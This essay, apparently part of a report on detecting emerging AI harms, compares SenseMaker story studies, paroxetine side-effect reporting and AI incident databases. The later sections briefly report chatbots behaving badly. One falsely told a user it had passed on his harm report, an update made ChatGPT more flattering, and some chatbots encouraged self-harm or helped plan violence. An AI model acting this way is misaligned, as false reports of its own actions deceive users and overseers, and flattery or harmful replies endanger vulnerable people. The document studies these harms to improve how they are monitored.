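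Storytellers and analysts may also understand the same question differently. *The Triple-S Project SenseMaker® Experience* (Casella, Magara and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot on rural water supplies in which the project team would have answered the signifiers for some stories completely differently from the people who told them. The storytellers may have known something that the team didn't, which is what the method is meant to reveal, but Casella and colleagues suspected that the questions contained too much project jargon. The marks alone can't show which explanation is right. A team could find out by asking a few dozen storytellers why they put their marks where they did, preferably before collecting the other stories.

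### Oxfam's experience

Oxfam bought a SenseMaker licence in early 2017. In *The good and the ‘not so good’ of our experiences with SenseMaker*, Mager looks back on the charity's case studies, all of which she had worked on to some degree. SenseMaker had probably done more than any other method she had used to make her question her assumptions, and it sometimes led to insights that she doubts other methods would easily have produced. But she thinks a more standard tool could sometimes have given Oxfam what it needed with less time and effort.

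Her most serious worry is the clustering illusion, the tendency to see patterns in random data. If 200 marks were scattered at random over a triad and the triangle were divided into 25 equal parts, each part would contain 8 marks on average, but the fullest would typically have about 14 and the emptiest about 3. An analyst who didn't know the marks were random could easily come up with a reason for the crowded part.

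Having many questions makes this worse. A practitioner writing for The Cynefin Company observes that even 12 or 13 questions produce more possibly interesting patterns than anyone has time to examine. Thirteen questions can be paired in 78 ways. If none of them were related, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about four apparent relationships. Testing only the pairs that look striking in the plots raises the false alarm rate above 5% by an unknown amount.

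Mager found that the SenseMaker software did not help much with this. She never managed to document an analysis well enough for somebody else to repeat it, and she rarely felt that the results were beyond dispute. When Oxfam needed a high degree of confidence, it used other software to test for significant differences. Guijt and colleagues say that outside statistical programs are commonly used, so a team today can write its analysis as code that others can run. The team would still have to report how many patterns it looked at before it picked one.

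Mager also doubts that the method removes the pressure to give the "right" answer. In most aid projects, an interviewer collects the story and helps the storyteller with the signifiers, and even highly trained interviewers can influence the answers. A study of chatbot users could do without interviewers, because its participants already use apps, but then no interviewer could encourage people who doubt that their story is worth telling.

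### The Haiti study

*The Distribution and Consequences of Sexual Misconduct Perpetrated by Peacekeepers in Haiti* (Vahedi, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) analyses stories from Haiti, where the United Nations ran a peacekeeping mission from 2004 to 2017. Between June and August 2017, Haitian research assistants approached people aged 11 and over in markets, at bus stops and in other public places within 30 kilometres of selected peacekeeping bases. The assistants recorded the stories on tablets in Haitian Creole, and the average story took about 90 seconds.

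People could choose among three prompts. One asked for the best or worst experience of a woman or girl in the community who had dealt with UN personnel. Another asked about an opportunity or danger that the UN presence had brought to a particular woman or girl. The third asked what happened when a woman or girl requested support after dealing with UN personnel. None of the survey's questions mentioned sexual abuse, and the assistants did not steer people towards it.

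The team collected 2,541 stories from 2,191 people, who could tell up to four each. Of these, 680 (27%) described sexual misconduct by peacekeepers. Others were about jobs, better security, friendships, a cholera outbreak, tear gas and stolen goats. By comparison, the UN received 119 formal allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse against the mission's peacekeepers from 2007 to March 2021.

Vahedi and colleagues counted stories, not incidents, so their total being almost six times the UN's doesn't mean that the stories revealed six times as many cases. Only 83 of the 680 misconduct stories were about the storyteller. Most were about somebody else in the community, and others were about friends or relatives or were things people had heard or read, so a well-known case could appear many times. In Port Salut, 180 of 364 stories described misconduct, compared with 25 of 220 around the bases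 at Morne Casse and Fort Liberté. Peacekeepers may have behaved much worse in Port Salut, or many people there may have been talking about the same events. If people told each incident six times on average, the 680 stories would describe about 113 incidents, fewer than the UN's 119.

The study also counted any sexual contact as misconduct, following UN policy, which discourages all sexual relations between peacekeepers and the people they are there to help. This included long-term relationships that people saw as consensual, and cases where peacekeepers had fathered children. So even the 83 first-hand stories can't be compared directly with the 119 allegations.

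The prompts didn't ask about abuse, but they were about women, girls and peacekeepers, and two explicitly invited bad experiences. A general question about life near the base would probably have produced a lower share. The 27% is a share of the stories people chose to tell in response to these prompts, not of women, peacekeepers or encounters.

The study used a convenience sample of people who were out in public during the day and willing to talk. Vahedi and colleagues think it probably missed some women with domestic duties, older people and people with disabilities. About 70% of the participants were male, and men told 74% of the misconduct stories, so most of these stories were second-hand accounts by men, mainly about women and girls. The women themselves might have told more stories or different ones.

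Even with these limits, the study shows that people brought up sexual misconduct hundreds of times without being asked about it, in about three months of short conversations in public places. For about three-quarters of those stories, the storyteller said that others must hear the story and take action. The UN's list of allegations would not have shown how widely people knew about the problem or how strongly they felt about it. The open question also drew some stories about the abuse of men and boys, although all three prompts asked about women and girls.

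The misconduct came to light because people read the answers to an open question. Self-interpretation had little to do with it, since no signifier covered whether the story involved sex. The research assistants sorted the stories immediately after collecting them, and the lead author checked their decisions. An ordinary survey with a text box might have revealed the misconduct too.

Storytellers described the emotional tone of 161 of the misconduct stories, or 24%, as positive or strongly positive. An official applying the UN's definition would have classified all of these as misconduct without noticing this difference. Some of the storytellers may have welcomed a relationship or the money that came with it, or they may have been thinking of another part of the story. Their answers don't rule out harm, but the group is large enough that anyone designing a remedy would want to read its stories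 separately.

On one dyad, storytellers marked whether the events had led the community to want to engage with the UN or to reject it. Those with a first-hand account of sexual misconduct were 4.5 times as likely to mark rejection as those with a positive or neutral first-hand account. For stories about other community members, the figure was 2.5. Stories about other kinds of wrongdoing were similarly associated with rejection, so the link isn't specific to sexual misconduct.

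This harm was also not emerging in the sense that matters for Ruth. The UN had defined sexual exploitation and abuse in a 2003 policy, and the researchers included adolescents because earlier reports suggested that young girls were affected. The Haiti research is good evidence that stories can bring out a known harm that people rarely report, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal one nobody has thought of.

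The researchers ran a similar study near six bases in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. Vahedi, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two countries in *Peacekeepers and Local Women and Girls* and found that people generally thought the peacekeepers had started the contact. Congolese men were the most likely to say so. Congolese women, and Haitians of both sexes, were more likely than Congolese men to say that the women and girls had started it. The balance of men and women in a sample can therefore change what the marks seem to show, even when everyone answers the same question.

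### A surprise in Congo and none in Ghana or Uganda

Guijt and colleagues cite another Congolese study as an example of finding "unknown unknowns". The aid agency Catholic Relief Services wanted to improve a programme on nutrition, food security and incomes, and used SenseMaker to look for local practices it could expand. In the study, 41% of participants identified armed conflict and, to a lesser extent, insecurity, theft and domestic violence as the most important shocks they faced. This surprised the agency, which found extra money for peacebuilding and trauma healing.

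This is closer to what a search for emerging AI harms would need, because the stories raised a subject missing from the programme's plans and the organisation acted on them. But that subject, armed conflict in Congo, was already widely known, and a few open interviews might have been enough to add it to the plans. Agency staff also helped write the guide, which doesn't discuss what a cheaper method would have found.

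The water pilot that Casella and colleagues describe went much worse. Triple-S, a project to improve rural water services, tried SenseMaker for 18 months in 2011 and 2012. It collected 1,256 stories in Ghana, 842 from water users and 414 from professionals, and another 390 in a second round in Uganda. These numbers are well above the recommended minimum, yet staff and partners concluded that the stories only confirmed what they already knew. An expert consultant went through the data more than once and also found nothing surprising. Casella and colleagues write that "not a single decision" within the project came out of the analysis.

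Officials at a workshop in Ghana took offence at a story about a borehole in a cemetery and did not believe it until participants from the same region confirmed it. The project had no way to turn a single startling story into a decision, and it spent most of its effort looking for patterns.

Water users talked readily, often hoping that somebody would fix their supply, but it was harder to get stories from professionals. In the first Ugandan round, fewer than 10% of over 100 professionals responded to an email request. Later, the project offered members of a network of water organisations a chance to win a smartphone and sent them weekly reminders, which produced two stories. A video booth at a conference collected 109 stories in three days, but each cost about €166.

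Casella and colleagues blame the failure on the project as much as on the method. The team had no proper sampling plan, collected stories too rarely to see changes over time, and received too little training. They still regard SenseMaker as useful elsewhere. That may be fair, but no field study can show that the method doesn't work if every failure is blamed on the people who used it. There may also have been nothing new to find. The professionals had worked on rural water for years, and the team had built its signifiers from the project's own principles. The prompt for users asked about a moment when they were satisfied or dissatisfied with their water supply, which left little room for unexpected subjects.

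Neither outcome shows how often SenseMaker finds something new. Organisations are more likely to write up studies that surprised them, so measuring this would require a list of studies drawn up before anyone knew the results.

### No published study of AI users

No published study appears to have used SenseMaker to collect people's stories about how AI systems affect them. Companies may have done this privately, since Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many commercial uses of the method remain undocumented. Researchers are still working on ways to gather brief stories at scale. *Micro-narratives*, for example, introduces a technique to help people describe their experiences whatever their writing ability. But nobody seems to have shown that self-interpreted stories can reveal a harm from AI before other channels do.

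The Haitian results may not apply well to chatbots. Peacekeepers lived near the storytellers, and neighbours could see who visited whom and which children had foreign fathers. Only about 12% of the misconduct stories were about the storyteller. Ruth talks to the chatbot in her flat in the evenings, and perhaps three people have noticed that she no longer comes to dinner. A study of chatbot users would collect fewer second-hand accounts of each case, so it would need more storytellers to pick up the same number of cases. But it would have less trouble with duplicates, except for cases that had been in the news.

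Recruitment would need to change as well. The assistants in Haiti found people at markets and bus stops, where they were unlikely to meet anyone who had stopped going out. An invitation inside the chatbot app would reach Ruth, but the company would have to agree to it, and her sister would not see it. A team could send separate invitations to users and to the people close to them and, as the Haitian survey did, ask both groups whom the story is about. It could then compare the first-hand and second-hand stories to see whether relatives describe changes that users do not mention.

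## Side-effect reporting in medicine

Since the 1960s, drug regulators have mostly waited for reports to reach them, whereas teams that use SenseMaker ask people for stories. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The UK's Yellow Card scheme for reporting side effects dates from 1964. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft guide from CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations, describes how the World Health Organization responded to the thalidomide cases in 1968 with a programme for sharing reports between countries.

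Specialists call this work pharmacovigilance, and its record is mixed. British regulators took only about two years to notice that people had trouble coming off the antidepressant paroxetine. They needed another decade to accept how severe the trouble could be, even though some of the earliest reports described its most distinctive symptom.

### From a yellow card to a warning

Suppose it is 1992, and a patient tells her GP that she stopped taking paroxetine two days ago and now feels electric shocks in her head whenever she looks from side to side. The GP suspects the drug and fills in a yellow card. He doesn't need proof, because the scheme requires only a suspicion.

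The card goes to the regulator, now called the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to the MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), a letter to one of the scheme's critics, a report is valid if it contains a suspected drug, a suspected reaction, and an identifiable patient and reporter. Staff enter it in a database, look for duplicates, code each reaction with a term from a standard vocabulary, and keep an image of the original card. If the reaction is serious and the card lacks important details, they may ask the GP for them.

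One card can produce several database entries. Medawar and Herxheimer (2003), in *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users*, found that the average card on paroxetine produced 2.2 entries. By the end of 2002, doctors and other professionals had sent in 8,625 cards on the drug, which were recorded as 19,017 reactions under 1,067 terms. This GP's patient might appear once under "drug withdrawal reaction" and again under "paraesthesia" (tingling or pins and needles).

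Analysts then look for terms that come up unusually often with one drug, partly with disproportionality statistics. They also judge whether the drug was to blame in individual cases, often with the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions. A reaction scores points for starting after the patient took the drug, going away when she stopped and coming back when she took it again, and it loses a point if something else could have caused it. A total of 0 or less makes the link doubtful, 1 to 4 possible, 5 to 8 probable, and 9 or more definite (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). Withdrawal reactions fit this scale badly because they start when the patient stops the drug and go away when she restarts it.

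Reports can't usually establish cause, so the MHRA follows up a signal with clinical trials and studies of medical records. A committee of experts weighs the evidence. The regulator can then warn doctors, change the leaflet in the packet, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from the market. Paroxetine went on sale in the UK as Seroxat in 1991. In February 1993, the regulator told doctors in its bulletin about 78 reports of withdrawal symptoms.

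### The American system in 2026

In the US, reports on medicines go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its main drug database received over two million in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. Judging them one by one takes a lot of expert time. Lopez and colleagues tested whether AI agents could help by gathering the evidence for a junior assessor, who then scored it. The final verdict matched that of human experts for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-reaction pairs. After allowing for chance, agreement was much weaker on whether something else could have caused the reaction, which is also the hardest question in Ruth's case.

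Until 2026, the FDA processed adverse event reports in seven databases. The ASCO Post's *FDA Consolidates Systems Into One Cohesive Adverse Event Monitoring Tool* puts their running costs at about $37 million a year. On 11 March 2026, the agency launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), and expects it to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS immediately replaced the databases for drugs, cosmetics, and animal medicines and foods. According to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, the FDA planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. The FDA also lists VAERS, the vaccine system, among those that AEMS replaces, but says it runs VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and will display its data in AEMS.

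The FDA wants the platform to make its data more consistent. It should also help analysts notice when people report the same problem with different types of products, such as a drug and a device. But the platform covers only products that the FDA regulates, and general-purpose chatbots are not on its list.

### Most reactions go unreported

Medawar and Herxheimer cite near-official estimates that fewer than one in ten reportable reactions reach the Yellow Card scheme, and suspect the true figure is closer to 1%. A survey of the scheme's first 20 years found that only 16% of doctors in the National Health Service had ever sent a card, and 7.4% of all doctors had sent 80% of the cards.

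Withdrawal reactions to paroxetine allow a rough check. In 2004, an expert group of the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the UK regulator, published a review of paroxetine and similar antidepressants. In trials where patients came off their tablets gradually, 29.9% of those coming off paroxetine had an adverse event, compared with 20.1% of those coming off a placebo. Coming off the drug therefore seems to have caused problems for about 10% of patients.

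The review also includes results from prescription event monitoring, in which researchers write to the doctors who prescribe a new drug and ask what has happened to each patient since. The doctors recorded withdrawal reactions in 0.17% of the patients who stopped paroxetine, less than a fiftieth of the trial figure. Many of the reactions in the trials were mild and might not have been worth mentioning to a doctor, but about 15% of the events in the paroxetine group were severe. If the same share of the excess was severe, severe reactions alone would have affected about 1.5% of patients, more than eight times the rate the doctors recorded for all withdrawal reactions.

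These doctors returned the form they were sent, so laziness is a poor explanation for the missing reports. CSM suggests that some patients never mentioned their symptoms and some doctors didn't recognise them as withdrawal. The Yellow Card scheme loses further reports because doctors have to take the initiative and are short of time.

Under-reporting is a bigger problem because it affects some drugs more than others. In one trial, researchers secretly replaced patients' antidepressants with a placebo for five to eight days and used a checklist of 43 symptoms. They found withdrawal problems in 66% of patients on sertraline and 60% of those on paroxetine. Yet doctors had sent in about ten times as many withdrawal reports per prescription for paroxetine as for sertraline. Other trials found fewer problems with sertraline, and CSM concluded that paroxetine was probably worse. But the reports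 may have greatly exaggerated the difference, perhaps partly because the 1993 bulletin had taught doctors to look for withdrawal reactions to paroxetine.

Television had a larger effect than official announcements on side-effect reporting for paroxetine. The BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast three editions on paroxetine, and the University of Bristol's *Panorama investigations linked to rise in adverse drug reports* (2006) describes a 61% rise in doctors' reports afterwards. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *TV investigations linked to increased adverse drug reports* gives the rates, which rose from 8.3 to 13.4 reports per 100,000 prescriptions after the programmes but only from 7.6 to 8.0 around official announcements about the drug.

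Most of the increase probably came from doctors reporting what they would otherwise have ignored. Some may have been new harm, since viewers who were frightened into stopping the tablets suddenly would be more likely to have withdrawal symptoms. Readers cannot tell the two apart from the numbers alone. A surge in complaints about a chatbot after a documentary would be just as ambiguous.

### The electric shocks

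About 4.4 million people watched the first *Panorama* programme in October 2002, and the BBC received 1,374 emails. *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs* (Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues, 2002) analysed these emails together with 862 earlier messages from an online forum that Medawar ran. Medawar and his colleagues were not neutral, since he had been in dispute with the regulator for years, two of the co-authors worked for the BBC, and the BBC paid him and Herxheimer £1,390 each for the analysis.

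About 17% of the emails were positive about paroxetine and 48% were negative, while the rest contained too little evidence that the writer had taken it. Some people credited the drug with saving their lives, but 40% of the positive emails also described significant problems with stopping it.

In both collections, the most distinctive complaint was what some users called "electric head", jolts inside the skull, often with a whooshing sensation. People found this hard to explain to their doctors. Many wrote that their doctor had denied that withdrawal symptoms existed or had blamed something else, such as returning anxiety. Some had brain scans or were treated for ear infections. Many had never connected their symptoms with the tablets, and were relieved to find strangers on the forum describing the same thing. David had a similar experience when he first heard other people talk about "AI psychosis".

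Medawar and Herxheimer then persuaded the MHRA to release Yellow Card data on paroxetine, which regulators rarely did. The entries for withdrawal reactions averaged about 40 words. Even so, five of the first 78 mentioned electric shock sensations, more than mentioned insomnia (three), tremor (three) or confusion (two). The 1993 bulletin had listed the other three symptoms but not electric shock sensations.

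The database made the sensation hard to find. The MHRA's letter, which was a reply to Medawar, accepted some of the criticisms of its coding and rejected others:

| What the card described | What the database recorded | The MHRA's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electric shock sensations during withdrawal (52 cards) | Paraesthesia | This doesn't reflect the reaction accurately, and the MHRA will ask for a better term |
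| The same sensations (6 entries) | Electric shock, under "injury and poisoning", as if from the mains | Wrong, and now corrected |
| Withdrawal symptoms (4 entries) | Travel sickness | Not an error, because the database then treated motion sickness as travel sickness |
| A suicide four days after suddenly stopping the drug | Onset after 181 days | The software counts from the first dose, and staff didn't always remove misleading figures |

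The MHRA also pointed out that its analysts look at the original cards when they investigate a risk. This safeguard works only once somebody suspects a problem, and an analyst who saw a list of cases of pins and needles had little reason to read the cards.

The difference between "serious" and "severe" also caused confusion. In the Department of Health's *Paroxetine* (2002), a letter to Medawar, an official explained that the two words have different meanings in drug regulation, and that most withdrawal symptoms from these antidepressants don't count as serious. In another letter, the Department accepted that all the reports in one set seemed to describe severe reactions, though it could not classify all of them as serious. A system that gives priority to serious reactions can therefore neglect symptoms that make people miserable for weeks, or a harm like Ruth's loss of her friends, which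 would probably not count as serious either.

### What the regulator accepted

Medawar and Herxheimer also claimed that suicidal behaviour was linked to changes in the amount of drug in the body. They read 91 reports of such behaviour and connected 49 to the first week of treatment, a dose increase or withdrawal. Many of these connections could not be seen in the codes, because details such as "after the second dose" appeared only in the text of the reports.

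CSM's expert group found the evidence for a link with dose changes "not robust". Depression is often at its worst when people first seek treatment, and a doctor may raise the dose because a patient is getting worse. A cluster of suicidal behaviour at those times could therefore come from the illness. Medawar and Herxheimer couldn't rule this out because they had no comparison group of similar patients not taking the drug, and Ruth's case has the same problem.

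The group was more receptive to what patients said about withdrawal. It considered 223 questionnaires collected by *Panorama* and the mental health charity Mind, 203 of which described at least one withdrawal reaction. Half the respondents called their worst symptom intolerable, and another third called it severe. An earlier study by the regulator's staff had concluded that such symptoms were rare and relatively mild. The 2004 review stated that some withdrawal reactions are severe and disabling, though it found no clear evidence that the drugs cause dependence as psychiatrists define it.

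Patients' accounts also led the group to recommend a system for direct reporting and a clearer leaflet. The manufacturer tested the leaflet on members of the public. The review warned doctors that raising the dose for a patient who becomes restless early in treatment may do harm. In 23 of the *Panorama* emails, people had described getting a higher dose when a lower one might have made more sense, sometimes after telling their doctors they felt worse. However, the most drastic decision, the June 2003 advice against giving paroxetine to under-18s with depression, came from clinical trial data rather than patients' accounts.

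The main objection to the patients' reports was that the patients had selected themselves. CSM noted that the questionnaires were a response to a critical television programme, were unlikely to represent patients in general, and couldn't be used to estimate how common a reaction was. Medawar and colleagues had already described their own samples as highly skewed, and most of the emails lacked basic details such as the dose. The programme had discussed suicide and violence, so it isn't surprising that 92 emails mentioned thoughts of violence or self-harm, compared with two Yellow Cards.

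This objection is weaker for the electric shocks. Forum users had described them for years before the broadcast, although they could have picked up the phrase from one another. The doctors who mentioned them on the first 78 cards did so before either the programme or the forum existed. When the MHRA later sent its own questionnaire with a list of possible withdrawal symptoms, 20 people ticked electric shock sensations and 25 ticked disturbed sleep, the most common symptom.

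The regulator had found paroxetine withdrawal in ordinary reports by 1993, so users' stories did not reveal a completely unknown harm. They did show what withdrawal felt like and how badly it could disrupt a life. The stories also suggested something newer about suicide and dose changes, but the experts were not convinced.

### When patients could report for themselves

In 2004, the UK's Yellow Card scheme still did not accept reports directly from patients. Social Audit (2004), the organisation behind Medawar's forum, quoted the explanation on the scheme's website that a doctor's or pharmacist's interpretation of the reaction was vital. In May 2004, an independent review recommended letting patients report directly, and a form for patients was in use from September 2005.

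*Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from health professionals over the same two-year period. The proportion of serious reactions was similar in both groups. Patients tended to list more suspected reactions per report, and they described them in more detail and wrote more often about the effects on their lives. The two groups also reported different patterns of drugs and reactions.

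Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' produced statistical signals for 47 serious reactions that were missing from the drugs' official product information, though the drugs may not have caused all of them. Medawar and Herxheimer mention an earlier Dutch study of paroxetine in which patients reported nine previously unidentified reactions as often as professionals did, and generally sooner.

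Pooling the two sets of reports also made some signals disappear, though fewer than it created. One possible cause is masking. If patients write mostly about weight gain and tiredness, a rash that stood out in the professionals' reports becomes a smaller share of the total. Complaints about a price rise can hide a harm in the same way. An analyst can guard against this by testing each group separately as well as together, though this produces more false alarms.

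Few patients knew that they could report side effects. In a 2009 survey, only 8.5% of the public had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, which was then 45 years old. Presumably even fewer people would know about a new scheme for AI when it launched.

### Where chatbots differ from drugs

On the Naranjo scale used in drug safety, Ruth's case would get 2 points because she lost touch with her friends after she started using the chatbot, and lose 1 because the friendships might have been failing anyway. A total of 1 makes the link "possible". If she gave up the chatbot for a month, started seeing her friends again, and then dropped them when she went back to it, that would raise the score to 4, which is still only "possible".

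The scale adds another point if a reaction gets worse at a higher dose, which would be just enough to make the link "probable". A chatbot has no dose, and although an analyst could count hours of use, an hour spent planning meals is hardly the same exposure as an hour spent confiding about work. The scale also gives a point for objective evidence, such as a test result. Lopez and colleagues' software automatically treated psychiatric disorders as subjective symptoms, and most of the harms that people attribute to chatbots would probably count as subjective too.

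A 20 mg paroxetine tablet contained the same dose of the same drug in 1995 as in 2002, so analysts could add up reports from all those years. The 92 entries on suicidal behaviour that the MHRA released took 12 years to accumulate. A company can change a chatbot overnight and keep the name, as OpenAI did when an update made ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025. Someone who complains in May about a problem that began "in the spring" may not know which version was responsible. An AI reporting scheme would need the exact date of the conversation or, better, a version number that the product attaches automatically. Even then, a version might be replaced before enough people had reported problems with it.

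Drug safety forms also focus on when a patient started a drug. Counted from that date, a suicide four days after stopping had an onset time of 181 days. Reddit users who grieved for a chatbot that a company had retired or altered were also reacting to a loss, which a form that records only when they began using the product would miss. The form should also record what had changed recently, including whether they had stopped using the product.

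Doctors don't prescribe chatbots, so an AI scheme would have no equivalent of the GP who fills in the card. A doctor can supply a medical history, suggest other explanations and notice when several patients have the same complaint. But the doctors in the paroxetine case filtered out much of what their patients said. Without doctors, an AI scheme would receive more first-hand detail, but also more reports that no trained person had checked. It would also depend on users knowing where to report harm. Allan Brooks turned to the chatbot itself, which falsely told him that it had passed on his report.

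Finally, AI has no agreed vocabulary of harms, which makes it hard to compare one company's figures with another's. But the medical vocabulary didn't guarantee accuracy, since reports of electric shocks were coded as pins and needles for over a decade. A new scheme could store people's own words as the main record and add codes later. The word "electric" appeared in 56 of the 1,370 entries on paroxetine withdrawal. A program that listed words unusually common in reports on one drug might well have picked it out, even if nobody had thought to search for it.

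## AI incident databases and reporting schemes

AI has no equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme, which the UK uses to collect reports of suspected side effects from medicines. The best-known public records of harm from AI are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both get most of their entries from news stories, so they are useful for harms that journalists have written about but very unlikely to include a harm that no journalist has heard of.

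### Databases built from the news

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he explains that he wanted AI companies to learn from a shared record of failures, as the aviation industry does. Anyone can submit an incident, and human editors decide what to include. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it had just over 750 incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 1,460 by mid-2026.

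Most of the 5,866 submissions behind those incidents were news articles, though contributors also sent legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. Just 123 named people sent 4,932 of the submissions, an average of about 40 each. Most of these contributors come across an article about an incident and pass it on, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group of volunteers happens to read.

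The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news platform supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The monitor is larger partly because it counts some events more than once. Its software groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so it may treat later coverage as a new event. If a newspaper reports a death in January, a lawsuit in June and a settlement the following spring, the monitor could record three incidents.

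Other entries are composites, which combine several stories or describe a general pattern. For example, the AI-generated summary of the OECD's *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* covers several investigations into chatbots that helped users plan violent attacks or gave harmful advice to mental health patients. But the AI-generated explanation of why the entry counts as an incident is about a study in which chatbots gave incorrect diagnoses. Counting this entry as one event would be wrong, but it isn't clear what the right number is.

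Human editors have trouble with this too. Paeth and colleagues found that some patterns of harm don't divide neatly into incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in an incident database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it, and get that record to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit its definition of an incident. If harms had a 50% chance of passing each filter, only 1 in 64 would appear in the database.

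The filters favour sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who can make themselves heard. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Ruth's story would probably fail at the second filter, because she doesn't blame the chatbot. Even if she posted about it and submitted the link, the editors would be looking for a discrete event, and she could describe only a gradual change.

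### A worked case on chatbots and self-harm

The number of entries also doesn't reliably show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. It can rise because a system harms more people per use, because more people use it, or because journalists have become interested. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately. The analyst starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period.

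Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, had the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or behaviour, or failing to discourage them.

The researchers first looked for matching entries in the databases. A language model found 2 in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 were six cases involving individuals, three reports of safety tests and three composites. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates from these 85 entries, four separate cases remained.

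The composites also distorted the estimates of how many conversations the entries represented. The estimated total for the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two composites. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, but the question was about how the chatbot replied, so the total is not a safe minimum.

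The researchers based their main estimate on company figures instead. OpenAI had said about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to their estimates of US chatbot users, which rose from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 60% of the replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

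| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled while harm per conversation fell, a combination that Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". The label can be misleading, since the number of harmful conversations still grew by about 1.6 million. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they found a 59% chance that the trend was "mitigating", a 32% chance that it was too unclear to classify, and a 10% chance that harm per conversation was rising.

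These probabilities depend on some generous assumptions. The researchers took the whole improvement from OpenAI's tests of its own models and applied it to every company's chatbots. OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it described as challenging, so the results probably exaggerate how often chatbots reply badly in ordinary conversations.

Annual totals also hide changes within each year. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 undesirable conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, but several times as many at the peak in July 2025, which was followed by a sudden drop.

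The databases contributed very little to the result. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that harms this private require surveys and data from the companies, and that their method "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms". The analyst has to name the harm before writing the question, just as staff at a drug regulator need a code before they can calculate a reporting ratio. The individual entries are more useful for finding new harms, because a person who reads six cases in detail may notice an unexpected similarity.

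### Collecting reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, which starts with a particular AI product instead of the news. People report specific experiences with that product, and an administrator combines the reports over time. The administrator acts when the reports meet some condition, such as a sequential test showing that one group sends far more than its share of reports.

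Adding up the entries in an incident database gives a rough count of news events by type, but it doesn't show how any one system behaves. For example, one entry in the AI Incident Database is about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software. The harm lay in the decision to use the software, not in a particular mistake it made.

The administrator can be the developer (a first party), an organisation that uses the product (a second party) or an outsider (a third party). Dai and colleagues illustrate all three:

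| Administrator | Who reports on what | Condition for action | Possible action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First party, such as OpenAI | Users report on ChatGPT | A new model flatters users dangerously | Go back to the previous version |
| Second party, such as a hospital | Healthcare workers report on an AI tool that writes up appointments | The tool makes errors that matter for treatment | Send feedback to the developer and guidance to staff |
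| Third party, such as a charity | Loan applicants report on a bank's algorithm | One group suffers much more harm than others | Gather evidence for a discrimination case |

The hospital example comes from a real product, but researchers grouped its feedback retrospectively rather than as it arrived. A hospital is well placed to run such a system because it can influence the developer and its staff have a reason to report errors. Ruth uses her chatbot at home, so no similar organisation acts as an intermediary between her and the company.

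Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, though companies may run private ones. So nobody can say yet how many people would submit reports, or whether those reports would reveal anything new.

Dai and colleagues' model from outside AI is VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, in which officials look for patterns across all the reports. They contrast it with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which deals with complaints one at a time. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank or other company concerned, which must respond. Customers therefore get an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns across the complaints, even though academics have found worrying patterns in the same data.

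This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an agency doesn't always reveal what led it to investigate a company. But the general risk is real. If fifty people complained to a chatbot company that they had lost touch with their friends, it could apologise to each of them, close each case, and still not notice that the complaints were about the same thing.

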